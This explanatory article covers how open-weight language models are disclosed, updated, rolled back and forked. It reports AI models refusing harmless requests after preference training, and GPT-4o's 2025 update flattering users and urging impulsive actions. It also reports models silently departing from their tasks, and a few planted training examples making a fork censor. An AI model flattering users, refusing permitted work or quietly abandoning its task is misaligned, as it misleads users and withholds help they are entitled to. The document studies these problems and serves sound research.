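The newspaper's smaller model would be cheaper. A university could afford to repeat a post-training stage, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat the pretraining to test one suspicion about it. Small models trained on the 150-billion-token sample might be a substitute. But Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score no better than chance on some tests, and such a model may have no stable opinions to measure.

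### What developers disclose, and what they stop disclosing

For most models, an investigation like this would end after the first step. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of what companies reveal, scores the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 items. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

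Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made the criteria for several items stricter in this edition and scored some companies for the first time. But Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing items it had disclosed before.

Companies that publish a model's weights may disclose little else. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A great many forks are based on those last three companies' models, so much of the open ecosystem depends on training data that outsiders cannot examine.

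A developer's record on one model is also a poor guide to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 of the index's items, all about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 items on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.1. In 24 comparisons of successive releases within ten families, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Later releases failed 38 items that their predecessors had met, and met 28 that their predecessors had failed.

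A new version of a model can disclose less in some areas even if its total score stays the same. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but shared only 14 of those items. Olmo 3 gained credit for describing its web crawling, the subjects its data covers and its hardware, but lost credit on the amount of computing used, who provided it and which other models it depended on. Meta's Llama 1 report named its data sources and gave the share of each. The Llama 2 report no longer met the three items on how the data was processed. The Llama 3.1 report met them again, but neither it nor the Llama 2 report has an equivalent breakdown of sources.

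The loss matters more for Llama, because its later training data is not public and investigators have only the description to go on. Anyone can examine Olmo 3's training data directly, however good or bad its description is.

Some of the 38 losses may only reflect missing documentation. Islam and Zaman gave a release credit for earlier documents only if the developer said that they still applied, so a company that had changed nothing would lose points if it didn't say so. They also used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring. Both authors then checked every score, but the second worked from the existing scores and could have been influenced by them.

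New full releases still appear. In September 2026 the chip-maker AMD published Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights, of which 2.8 billion are active per token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six public checkpoints, one for each major stage of training, along with the data mixtures, settings and code. An investigator can use these checkpoints to tell which stage a behaviour appeared in, but would need a series of checkpoints like Olmo's to find when during pretraining it appeared.

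### Who can make use of it?

Almost nobody has the skill or the chips to repeat a pretraining run, but other kinds of investigation require much less. This weakens the common objection that publishing all this material does little for ordinary users. Anyone with a web browser can use OLMoTrace. Four academics carried out the political study by sampling and labelling existing data, without training a new version of Olmo.

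Searching a model's training data can take far less work than building a model. For *Gaperon*, a French team (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) spent 15 months and more than a million chip-hours building a family of French and English models. They also searched Olmo 2's training data for leaked test questions, which required no training because they could use the search engine behind OLMoTrace. The team found that the filters developers use to pick out high-quality web pages tend to score leaked test questions very highly, so filtering for quality can raise a model's test scores without improving the model.

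Findings like these have changed models. Alexander Wettig, then at Princeton, and his colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, worked well as training data largely because it favoured the subjects that standard tests cover. Godey and colleagues cite this as their reason for building a filter that selects for good writing instead of educational value, although they also kept FineWeb-Edu in their training data. The resulting models did worse than most rivals on standard tests. But when another AI model judged the quality of their writing, the versions trained mainly on the filtered text tended to beat rivals in both languages.

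Olmo 3 is a second case. Researchers found that reinforcement learning could appear to work even with meaningless rewards if the model had already seen the test questions during mid-training. Nobody could check this properly on models whose training data was secret. Ai2 responded with an extra set of Olmo 3 models, called RL-Zero, and removed anything from their reinforcement learning data that overlapped with the earlier training data. Outsiders did only part of this work, since some of the researchers who reported the problem also worked on Olmo 3.

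Both changes concerned test scores and the quality of prose, which researchers in the field tend to study. It is harder to find a case in which outsiders traced flattery or a political slant to its source and a developer then retrained the model. The data needed to trace such behaviour in Olmo 3 is public, and a post-training experiment costs less than a year of a researcher's salary. But a charity worried about flattery would still have to persuade or pay a university group to study it.

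## How is a change for the worse found and undone?

A charity that can't afford to trace its AI tutor's flattery to a dataset can still test the versions from before and after an update on the same essays to see whether the flattery got worse. To undo the change, it needs the old weights or a checkpoint saved before the flattery got worse in training.

### Counting what an update broke

A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in one version of a model and is worse in the next. To find regressions, researchers give both versions the same prompts and mark every answer as a pass or a fail. A prompt that the old version passed and the new one fails is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, turned the count into a rate:

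negative flip rate = (prompts the old version passed and the new one fails) ÷ (all prompts tested)

Suppose the old version of a model passes 800 of 1,000 prompts and the new version passes 830. The developer can truthfully report a gain of three percentage points even if the new version passes 80 prompts that the old one failed and fails 50 that the old one passed. In that case the negative flip rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, and the new version is worse for anyone who relied on those 50 answers.

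Published rates are not always comparable, because papers divide by different numbers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of prompts that the old version passed, which would give 6.25% here. The usual rate can't exceed the new version's failure rate, so a very accurate model always has a low rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new version's failure rate. In the example, this gives 29%, because 50 of the new version's 170 failures were on prompts that the old version passed.

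Real updates show the same pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Most questions showed no reliable change, though more than half were so easy or so hard for the models that they could hardly have shown one. Among the rest, Llama improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, so a law clinic that upgraded Qwen because of its higher average might have ended up with a worse model for its work.

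The ten repetitions matter because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Testing each question only once, using the model's most probable answer, missed 42% of the questions on which the model's behaviour had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those on which it had not.

### Tone has no answer key

No program can check whether a tutor was too kind about an essay, so someone has to write down what counts as a pass, and a person or another model has to apply that standard to every reply. Human markers may like flattery. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which human annotators sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones.

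People can also agree about what changed but disagree about whether it is a regression. Suppose the charity's 1,000 test prompts are weak essays, and the new version is blunter about 50 of them. Teachers who want frankness will record 50 improvements, while an organisation for adults who were humiliated at school may record the same replies as 50 negative flips, a rate of 5%. Political answers can divide people in the same way. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, example answers made a small Llama model more neutral on immigration. Most newspapers would count that as an improvement, but a refugee charity might count it as a loss.

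A company that serves one version to everybody has to pick one of these standards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

The charity can at least make its own test fair by writing its pass criteria before it sees the new version's replies, collecting several replies to each essay, and having teachers mark them without knowing which version wrote which. The result will still reflect what those teachers value, but it will be hard to dismiss as the effect of someone's bad mood on the day of the update.

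### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

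Results on the standard test sets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. In a trial, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

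OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's trials with users also count thumbs-up ratings, among other measures. These trials were a poor way to catch the fault, because a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval.

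The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users could complain during those days, but only OpenAI could restore the old version, because it was on OpenAI's servers. Users also had little information about the update, which OpenAI had not announced in advance and later admitted it had described in too little detail in its release notes. One advantage of central control was that a single decision repaired the model for everyone. When an open model gets worse, each organisation that runs it has to notice the problem and reinstall the old version itself, and some never will.

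### Five ways to go back

People who hold a model's weights have several remedies, listed here in rough order of cost.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the old version | A surviving copy of the old weights | Every later improvement |
| Detach an adapter | An unwanted change stored apart from the main weights | Everything else the adapter taught |
| Blend old and new weights | Both versions, closely related | Some of the update's gains, if the blend leans too far towards the old version |
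| Subtract a learned change | Checkpoints from before and after it | Whatever else the model learned at that stage |
| Restart from a checkpoint | The checkpoint, data, code and chips | All later training, until someone repeats it |

Pinning an older version takes almost no effort, but it can lose improvements worth more than the behaviour it recovers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query. With one of its prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer version had got right.

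Sheng and Lu tried keeping both the old and new versions of a model and sending the 10% of prompts that looked riskiest to the old one. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems. In the other two, using the old version lost about as many correct answers as it gained. They also found no warning sign that reliably identified the risky prompts across different tasks and updates.

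An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained without changing the main weights. If the tutor's new habits came from an adapter, the charity can restore the earlier model by removing that file. This doesn't work if the developer has merged the adapter into the main weights and kept no separate copy. An adapter can also repair a faulty update. *MUSCLE* (2024) trained adapters to bring an updated model closer to its predecessor's correct answers, which cut negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summarisation.

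Blending, or weight interpolation, takes a weighted average of each number in the old model and the matching number in the new one:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is the new model at α = 0 and the old one at α = 1. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tried this on small models that sort text into categories. On requests to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining with more data raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, with a negative flip rate of 3.3%. A blended model had the same 83.4% accuracy and a negative flip rate of only 1.4%. The method takes little compute because one can adjust α after training, for example when users complain, without retraining.

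Blending the old and new weights works only when the two models are closely related. Schumann and colleagues had trained their new model starting from the old one. When they instead started from the original pretrained model, the new weights were three times as far from the old ones, and most blends performed worse than either model. Blending also works poorly when the new model has to learn something wholly new. In a test where the update added a fourth topic to a news classifier, no blend that kept the new accuracy had fewer negative flips than a model retrained in the ordinary way.

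These models were classifiers, and Schumann and colleagues left text generation to future work. Hugging Face applied the same operation to a chatbot when it used a nine-to-one average to restore SmolLM3's performance on long texts. That result is encouraging, but it involved recovering an ability and doesn't show that blending removes flattery equally well.

Subtraction is more selective. Someone with checkpoints from before and after the stage that taught the bad habit can calculate how far each weight moved during that stage, and take some or all of that movement out of the current model:

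θ_repaired = θ_current − λ·(θ_after − θ_before)

The constant λ sets how much to remove. Subtraction is the same calculation as blending if no training followed the faulty stage. If more training did follow, subtraction can in principle keep its effects, but the model may perform worse because the later stages were built on weights that subtraction has changed. The faulty stage will usually have taught the model useful things as well. Training on example answers made SmolLM3 more sycophantic but also taught it to hold a conversation, and subtracting that stage would weaken both effects.

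### Marin's two restarts

Restarting from a checkpoint takes the most resources, and the Marin team did it twice while training its 32-billion-weight model in the summer of 2025. The faults concerned training and test scores, since the model was a base model with no post-training. Marin's retrospective on the run describes the work well.

From early on, the model's loss jumped more often than it had in Marin's smaller model, and after about 70,000 training steps the jumps became persistent. Because the run was public, outsiders could see the jumps and comment on them. Some told the team that the model was doomed, while others thought the jumps were acceptable as long as the loss recovered quickly. The team tightened its limits on how far a single step could move the weights. At an outsider's suggestion, it also adopted a method from Olmo for skipping steps that looked abnormal. These measures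 made the jumps less severe but did not stop them, and at 80,000 steps the run became unstable.

The team then went back to the 80,000-step checkpoint several times. It first rebuilt the records kept by the optimizer, the program that decides how to adjust the weights, but the jumps returned after a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer, Muon, also failed. The team finally changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which keeps certain numbers within a steady range when the model works out which earlier words matter. The Olmo team and Google DeepMind had recommended it for large models in their reports, and Marin blamed its "hubris" for not using it from the start. The loaded weights did not quite suit the new design, so the loss rose at first, but it recovered within about ten billion tokens and the jumps disappeared.

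Marin lost little training in this restart because the discarded attempts were short. It lost more in the second restart. In the final phase, which finishes a model on better data, the team found two faults. Questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test, had entered the training data through an old cached file, and a weak shuffling method had probably put similar texts next to each other. Oddly, having seen the test questions seems to have hurt the model. The leaked copies used a different format from the standard test, on which the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with.

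The team discarded the phase and repeated it from the 160,000-step checkpoint with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data. This meant retraining on 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished model's total. The average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1. The score on WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, fell from 82.4 to 79.5, and five other scores fell by a point or less. The repeat also added a new set of Python code partway through, so the repairs do not account for the whole improvement.

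According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going on most days. A restart of this kind therefore doesn't need a large staff, but it does need a saved checkpoint and many chips, which Google donated. The charity with the writing tutor doesn't have the chips or a donor to supply them.

### Choosing a stage of Apertus 1.5

Post-training is cheaper to repeat, provided the developer has published a checkpoint from each stage. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus did so for version 1.5, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, tested both models after every stage. The smaller one went through an extra stage at the end, which trained it on the project's charter, a published list of principles for how the model should answer. These are some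 of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Model | Example answers | Reinforcement learning | Preference training | Charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70B | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 | None |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 70B | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | None |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8B | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Use of software tools (BFCL v3) | 8B | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
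| Agreement with the charter | 8B | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Programming in thinking mode (HumanEval) | 8B | 51.4 | 38.0 | 32.6 | 26.2 |

Xu and colleagues note that every stage raised both models' overall averages on the 37 tests that guided their work. But the smaller model's programming score in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, fell at every stage and ended at about half its starting value. With thinking mode off, its score on the same test stayed between 83 and 86, so someone who checked only that mode would have missed the fall. The team also set aside six tests that it never used when choosing checkpoints, and the smaller model's average on those fell from 52.6 to 51.7 during charter training.

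Each training stage's score is an average, so a stage that raises it by two points may still make the model fail many prompts it used to answer correctly. Outsiders can count these failures, called negative flips, by downloading the checkpoints and running their own prompts on each one.

Different faults also enter at different stages. SmolLM3 became more sycophantic when it was trained on example answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that silently depart from the task they were given, and found the smallest effect, at most 6 percentage points, in checkpoints trained on example answers without explicit safety tuning. Models that had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning from human feedback consistently showed larger effects, up to 32 points. Someone trying to undo that fault would go back to a checkpoint from before preference training, but this would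 not have removed SmolLM3's sycophancy, which had increased at an earlier stage.

Suppose the charity moves its tutor to the smaller Apertus model and finds that it refuses harmless requests, such as help with a short story about a burglary. Xu and colleagues report that such refusals rose sharply during preference and charter training. The charity could go back to the checkpoint from the end of reinforcement learning, but the model's score for agreement with the charter would drop from 66.7 to 34.3. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which another AI model judges the quality of its replies, would drop from 42.7 to 20.6. The old checkpoint would probably refuse less but write worse replies, making it a poor choice for a writing tutor.

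The charity could instead make a fork by starting from that checkpoint and repeating the preference training with some of the pairs changed, so that the better answer helps with the burglary story and the worse one refuses. It could reuse the original pairs and the training code, which Xu and colleagues published.

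## How does a fork give a model different behaviour?

To get help with its burglary story, the charity would repeat the preference training with different pairs, which changes nearly every weight in the model by a small amount. This is called full fine-tuning, and it is the simplest way to make a fork. It became the usual way to adapt language models around 2018, and large projects such as Apertus still post-train their models this way in 2026. Its main drawback is the memory it needs. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and the optimizer's records. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 chip.

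### Training a small correction

In 2021 researchers at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to train an adapter, the kind of file the charity could detach to undo an unwanted change.

A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

where W stays fixed and training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W.

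Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W. But the changes must be combinations of 16 patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change each weight independently. B usually starts as all zeros, so before training the fork behaves exactly like the original. The optimizer stores data only for B and A, so the fixed weights take up most of the memory. For the eight-billion-weight model they take about 16 gigabytes, so one chip is enough.

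The best rank for an adapter depends on what the fork has to learn. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexMoRE, a design from a Danish project that trains adapters for different subjects. The researchers found that multi-step reasoning needed higher ranks, while lower ranks were enough for recalling facts. These results give little guidance on which rank to use for a change of tone, such as making a tutor more frank.

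### Adding two forks together

Merging makes a fork out of models that other people have already trained. An early method for fine-tuned models, the "model soup" of 2022, simply averages the weights of several copies. Task arithmetic, from 2023, works with the differences between models. A task vector is what fine-tuning added to the base model's weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

To combine several changes, one adds their task vectors to the base:

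θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The constant λ sets how strongly to apply them. The arithmetic is the same as for subtracting a faulty training stage, with the sign reversed. It involves no training, so an ordinary computer with enough memory can do it in minutes for a small model.

Suppose one group has trained the tutor to be frank and another has trained it to be gentle with nervous learners. Two of the weights might look like this, with λ set to 1:

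| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Frank fork | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gentle fork | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Frank task vector | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Gentle task vector | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Merged model | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The two groups moved the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes mostly cancel and it ends up close to its original value. The second weight ends up further from its original value than either group moved it. Neither group tested a model with these values.

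Later methods try to reduce such interference. TIES, from 2023, adds up the positive and negative changes to each weight separately and keeps only those on the side with the larger total. In the example, it would keep the frank fork's +0.4 and discard the gentle fork's −0.3. DARE, from 2024, drops many of the changes before merging and enlarges the rest. TIES in effect chooses between two ways of treating learners by comparing the sizes of two numbers, so the teachers would still have to read the merged tutor's replies.

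Developers still merge models in 2026, and some of the links in Snowball's lineage are merges, but merging does not always work. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a seven-billion-weight Olmo 2 model on mathematics, code, software tool use, and safety, then averaged the weights. Across 19 tests, the merged model scored 36.9, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. When they included mid-training, the merged model scored only 6.5. They suspect that mid-training had moved the copies too far apart for averaging to work, which can also happen when blending an old version with a new one.

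### Replacing one part at a time

Another way to avoid conflicts is to give each change its own part of the model. Ai2 has tried this with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer in this design contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each token.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from a seven-billion-weight model they had trained on public web text. Seven more collections of text, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers, stood in for data whose owners would not share it. For each collection, they placed a new expert beside a frozen one from the public model and trained only the new expert and its part of the router, on 50 billion tokens. Because every new expert learned to work with the same frozen one, the researchers could combine them all in one model without pooling the data.

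The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, and the public model averaged 42.4. Ordinary copies of the public model, each trained further on one of the collections, scored below 42.4 because they lost general ability as they specialised. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. A newspaper that contributed an expert could therefore withdraw it later. While the expert was in use, there would still be a small risk of someone extracting the newspaper's training documents. The researchers could extract 0.7% of the training documents they tried to recover from the model with the mathematics expert in place.

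FlexOlmo's recipe mainly adds knowledge and skill, and it broke down when Ai2 applied it to post-training. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* reports that with all the shared weights frozen, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. Habits such as reasoning before answering depend partly on weights that every expert shares. Morrison and colleagues designed a new recipe, BAR, to deal with this:

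1. For each skill, they built a model with two experts, one frozen to preserve the original's abilities and one to train.
2. They unfroze more of the shared weights at each stage. Mid-training changed none of them, training on example answers changed the layers that read and produce tokens, and reinforcement learning could change them all.
3. They put the experts into one model and averaged the shared weights that had drifted apart.
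4. They trained the router alone, on 5% of the example answers.

The model built with BAR scored 49.1 overall. Retraining the whole model, including mid-training, scored 50.5 but requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the data. BAR is more useful when one part needs replacing. When the team swapped in a better coding expert and retrained only the router, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and no other category moved by more than two points.

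Of the four experts, the safety expert comes closest to changing the model's conduct. Adding it last raised the model's score on safety tests from 74.9 to 94.0 and left its other skills roughly as they were. But the experts' effects overlap. The mathematics expert had already raised the original model's safety score by 21 points, because its training included general example answers meant to preserve conversational ability. The finished model was also worse at conversation than the original. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, a loss that would outweigh the gains for a writing tutor.

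It is unclear whether a group could add or swap a "frankness expert" in the same way. A router can easily recognise mathematics and code, but a tutor should be frank about any subject. Each extra expert also makes the model bigger and more expensive to run, and anyone who updates the original model has to retrain every expert. FlexMoRE reduces the size by replacing most of FlexOlmo's experts with adapters. According to Ai2, the best version of FlexMoRE outperformed a set of full-size experts while using less than a third as many weights. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* describes a later design, EMO, whose experts specialise during pretraining without being assigned subjects. Cutting EMO to a quarter of its experts lowers its performance by about one percentage point.

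### R1 1776

The most discussed attempt to change a model's politics through a fork used ordinary fine-tuning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, R1 either refused to answer or recited the official position. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 but said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", eWeek reported. In February it released a fork called R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

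*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how Perplexity made its uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about those topics in several languages and used it to find 40,000 prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on these answers.

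Perplexity tested R1 and R1 1776 on 1,000 prompts about frequently censored topics and had people and AI models judge the answers. R1 censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 censored none. The two models scored nearly the same on four standard tests of language and mathematics. The largest difference was on a mathematics competition, where R1 scored 80.96% and R1 1776 scored 79.8%.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as providing "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The test supports a narrower claim, because the judges looked for evasion and censorship, and a one-sided answer could pass if it was direct. Perplexity also chose the topics, produced the training answers and wrote the test, so independent checks are especially useful.

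A few weeks later, China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tested the free version on Perplexity's site (*Rehabilitating DeepSeek*, 2025). In English the fork handled most contentious topics with more nuance than R1, but its answers in Chinese were largely unchanged. It still said in Chinese that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times", and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. The article quotes only a few answers, so it shows that the fork could fail in Chinese but not how often.

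The second check, by Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, was more systematic. It used their tool that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, instead of working through a fixed list. They tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. The ordinary copy resisted censorship, but a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to fit on cheaper hardware, gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Quantization seems to have partly undone the fork's change in behaviour, and Perplexity's test of the full model could not have shown this. Anyone who adopts a fork for its behaviour should test the exact copy they will run, in the languages their users speak.

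Critics also objected to the aim of the fork. The blog post *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025) argued that Perplexity had imposed a Western narrative and replaced one set of constraints with another. In *Report*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page, the user c0rnP1ex called the model anti-China propaganda and urged the AI community to reject it.

I think the charge that the fork replaces one ideology with another is right about some questions and wrong about others. If someone asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the fork replaces a refusal with an accurate account that readers can check against the historical record. But if they ask whether Taiwan ought to be independent, even an answer that sets out both positions depends on somebody's judgement about which arguments to include and how much weight to give them. Perplexity made that judgement for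 R1 1776, and the model card does not include the 40,000 answers for others to examine. Perplexity's test covered topics censored in China, so it can't show whether the fork is equally frank about matters that embarrass the US government.

Far fewer examples can be enough to make a model evasive. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the mixture. The fork censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of a fork trained without the 30 answers, so someone who compared only those scores would have missed the change. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that the added answers had not mentioned.

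### What a fork inherits

These cases suggest that a refusal can be fairly easy to add or remove, at least in the language of the training examples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is more than a thin mask over a neutral model, but not permanent. Rager and colleagues got a 70-billion-weight version of R1 to describe the Tiananmen protests, which it normally declined to discuss. The information was already in the weights, so a fork only had to change whether the model gave it.

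A fork can't bring out knowledge the original model never had. In the BAR experiment, four new experts raised the overall score by more than half, but the score on general knowledge barely changed, from 28.5 to 28.4. None of the experts was meant to teach general knowledge, so this isn't a failure, but it shows how much such a fork relies on the original's pretraining. If a base model was trained on little Javanese text, fine-tuning it on a few thousand polite answers in Javanese will not make it fluent.

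Slant can persist too, as Ceron and colleagues found with Olmo 3. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* offers stronger evidence on a related question, because it fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on the other's example answers. It then measured more than 30 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning did. Political opinions may behave differently from these biases, and Bhatia and colleagues did shift a Llama model's views on immigration with example answers. So a fork can change a model's opinions, but some of the old ones may remain.

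The evidence on refusals is more mixed. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from R1. *R1dacted* tested these models on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and they censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. They had learned R1's way of reasoning but hardly any of its refusals, presumably because few of the training examples contained refusals. Yet Rager and colleagues found clear signs of political censorship in the largest of the six. The two results are compatible if the remaining refusals cluster on a few topics, and *R1dacted* found that most of them concerned Tiananmen Square.

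It can also be hard to tell where an inherited answer came from. China Media Project found that Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a model from the Californian company Bespoke Labs, stated in both English and Chinese that Taiwan is part of China. Bespoke Labs had trained a Qwen model on answers from R1, so the answer could have come from either model.

### Going back to pretraining, and what forks cost

Someone who wants to change what a model learned in pretraining can resume pretraining on different text. By 2020 researchers had shown that this helps a model handle specialised material such as biomedical papers. Apertus 1.5 is a large-scale example. It isn't strictly a fork, because the same consortium controls both versions, but outsiders could follow the same steps from the published checkpoints.

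Xu and colleagues started from the finished Apertus 1.0 base models, already trained on 15 trillion tokens. They trained the 8B model on about four trillion more. They trained the 70B model on about two trillion more, half the planned amount, to free computing time for the next Apertus project. The extra training enabled the models to take in images and sound. About 60% of the 8B model's extra training still used text alone, to protect its existing abilities.

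The team also changed the training text. They tested each new source in a small trial, where it replaced 30% of the data in a final phase of training, and accepted it only if the trial model improved. Legal and medical sources had to improve results in their own field without making the model noticeably worse elsewhere. A community could use the same procedure to add its own newspapers or court records, if it had enough text and chips.

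The price can be estimated from the training speed. Xu and colleagues report 5,474 tokens per second per chip in the first stage, which only the smaller model could reach on their hardware. The table applies this speed throughout, assumes that the 70B model used its chips equally well, and uses the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues suggested for Olmo 3. The first row is a hypothetical fork of the charity's tutor, trained for three passes on 5,000 example answers of 600 tokens each.

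| Change | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8B tutor | 9 million | 0.5 | $1 |
| Continued pretraining, Apertus 1.5 8B | 4 trillion | 204,000 | $400,000 |
| Continued pretraining, Apertus 1.5 70B | 2 trillion | 890,000 | $1.8 million |

These rough figures cover only the final run. They leave out failed attempts, staff and the last stage of pretraining, which taught the models to handle longer texts. A small run also uses its chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed the charity would pay about $10.

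The charity would spend nearly all of its money on paying people. If a teacher needs 15 minutes to write and check each example, 5,000 examples take 1,250 hours, or about $31,000 at $25 an hour. The charity could start with a few hundred, since the Taiwan experiment shows how much a small number of consistent examples can change a model. It would then have to test whether the model had also become franker in situations where nobody wanted it to.

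Fine-tuning a model as large as R1 takes a lot of hardware, even for a short run. Full fine-tuning of its 671 billion weights, at 16 bytes each, would need the memory of at least 135 H100 chips, which together cost about $6,500 a day to rent. Running the finished fork, R1 1776, at two bytes per weight takes at least 17 of these chips, or about $300,000 a year at the same price. Quantizing the weights to one byte each would roughly halve that bill, but the same step brought the old refusals back in the smaller version.

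## What are forks used for in practice?

Few groups could afford to fork a model as large as R1, but small forks are cheap, and people have published hundreds of thousands of them on Hugging Face. Forks meant to change a model's values, as R1 1776 was, are hard to pick out because the site records how someone altered a model but seldom why.

### Compressing a model or changing it

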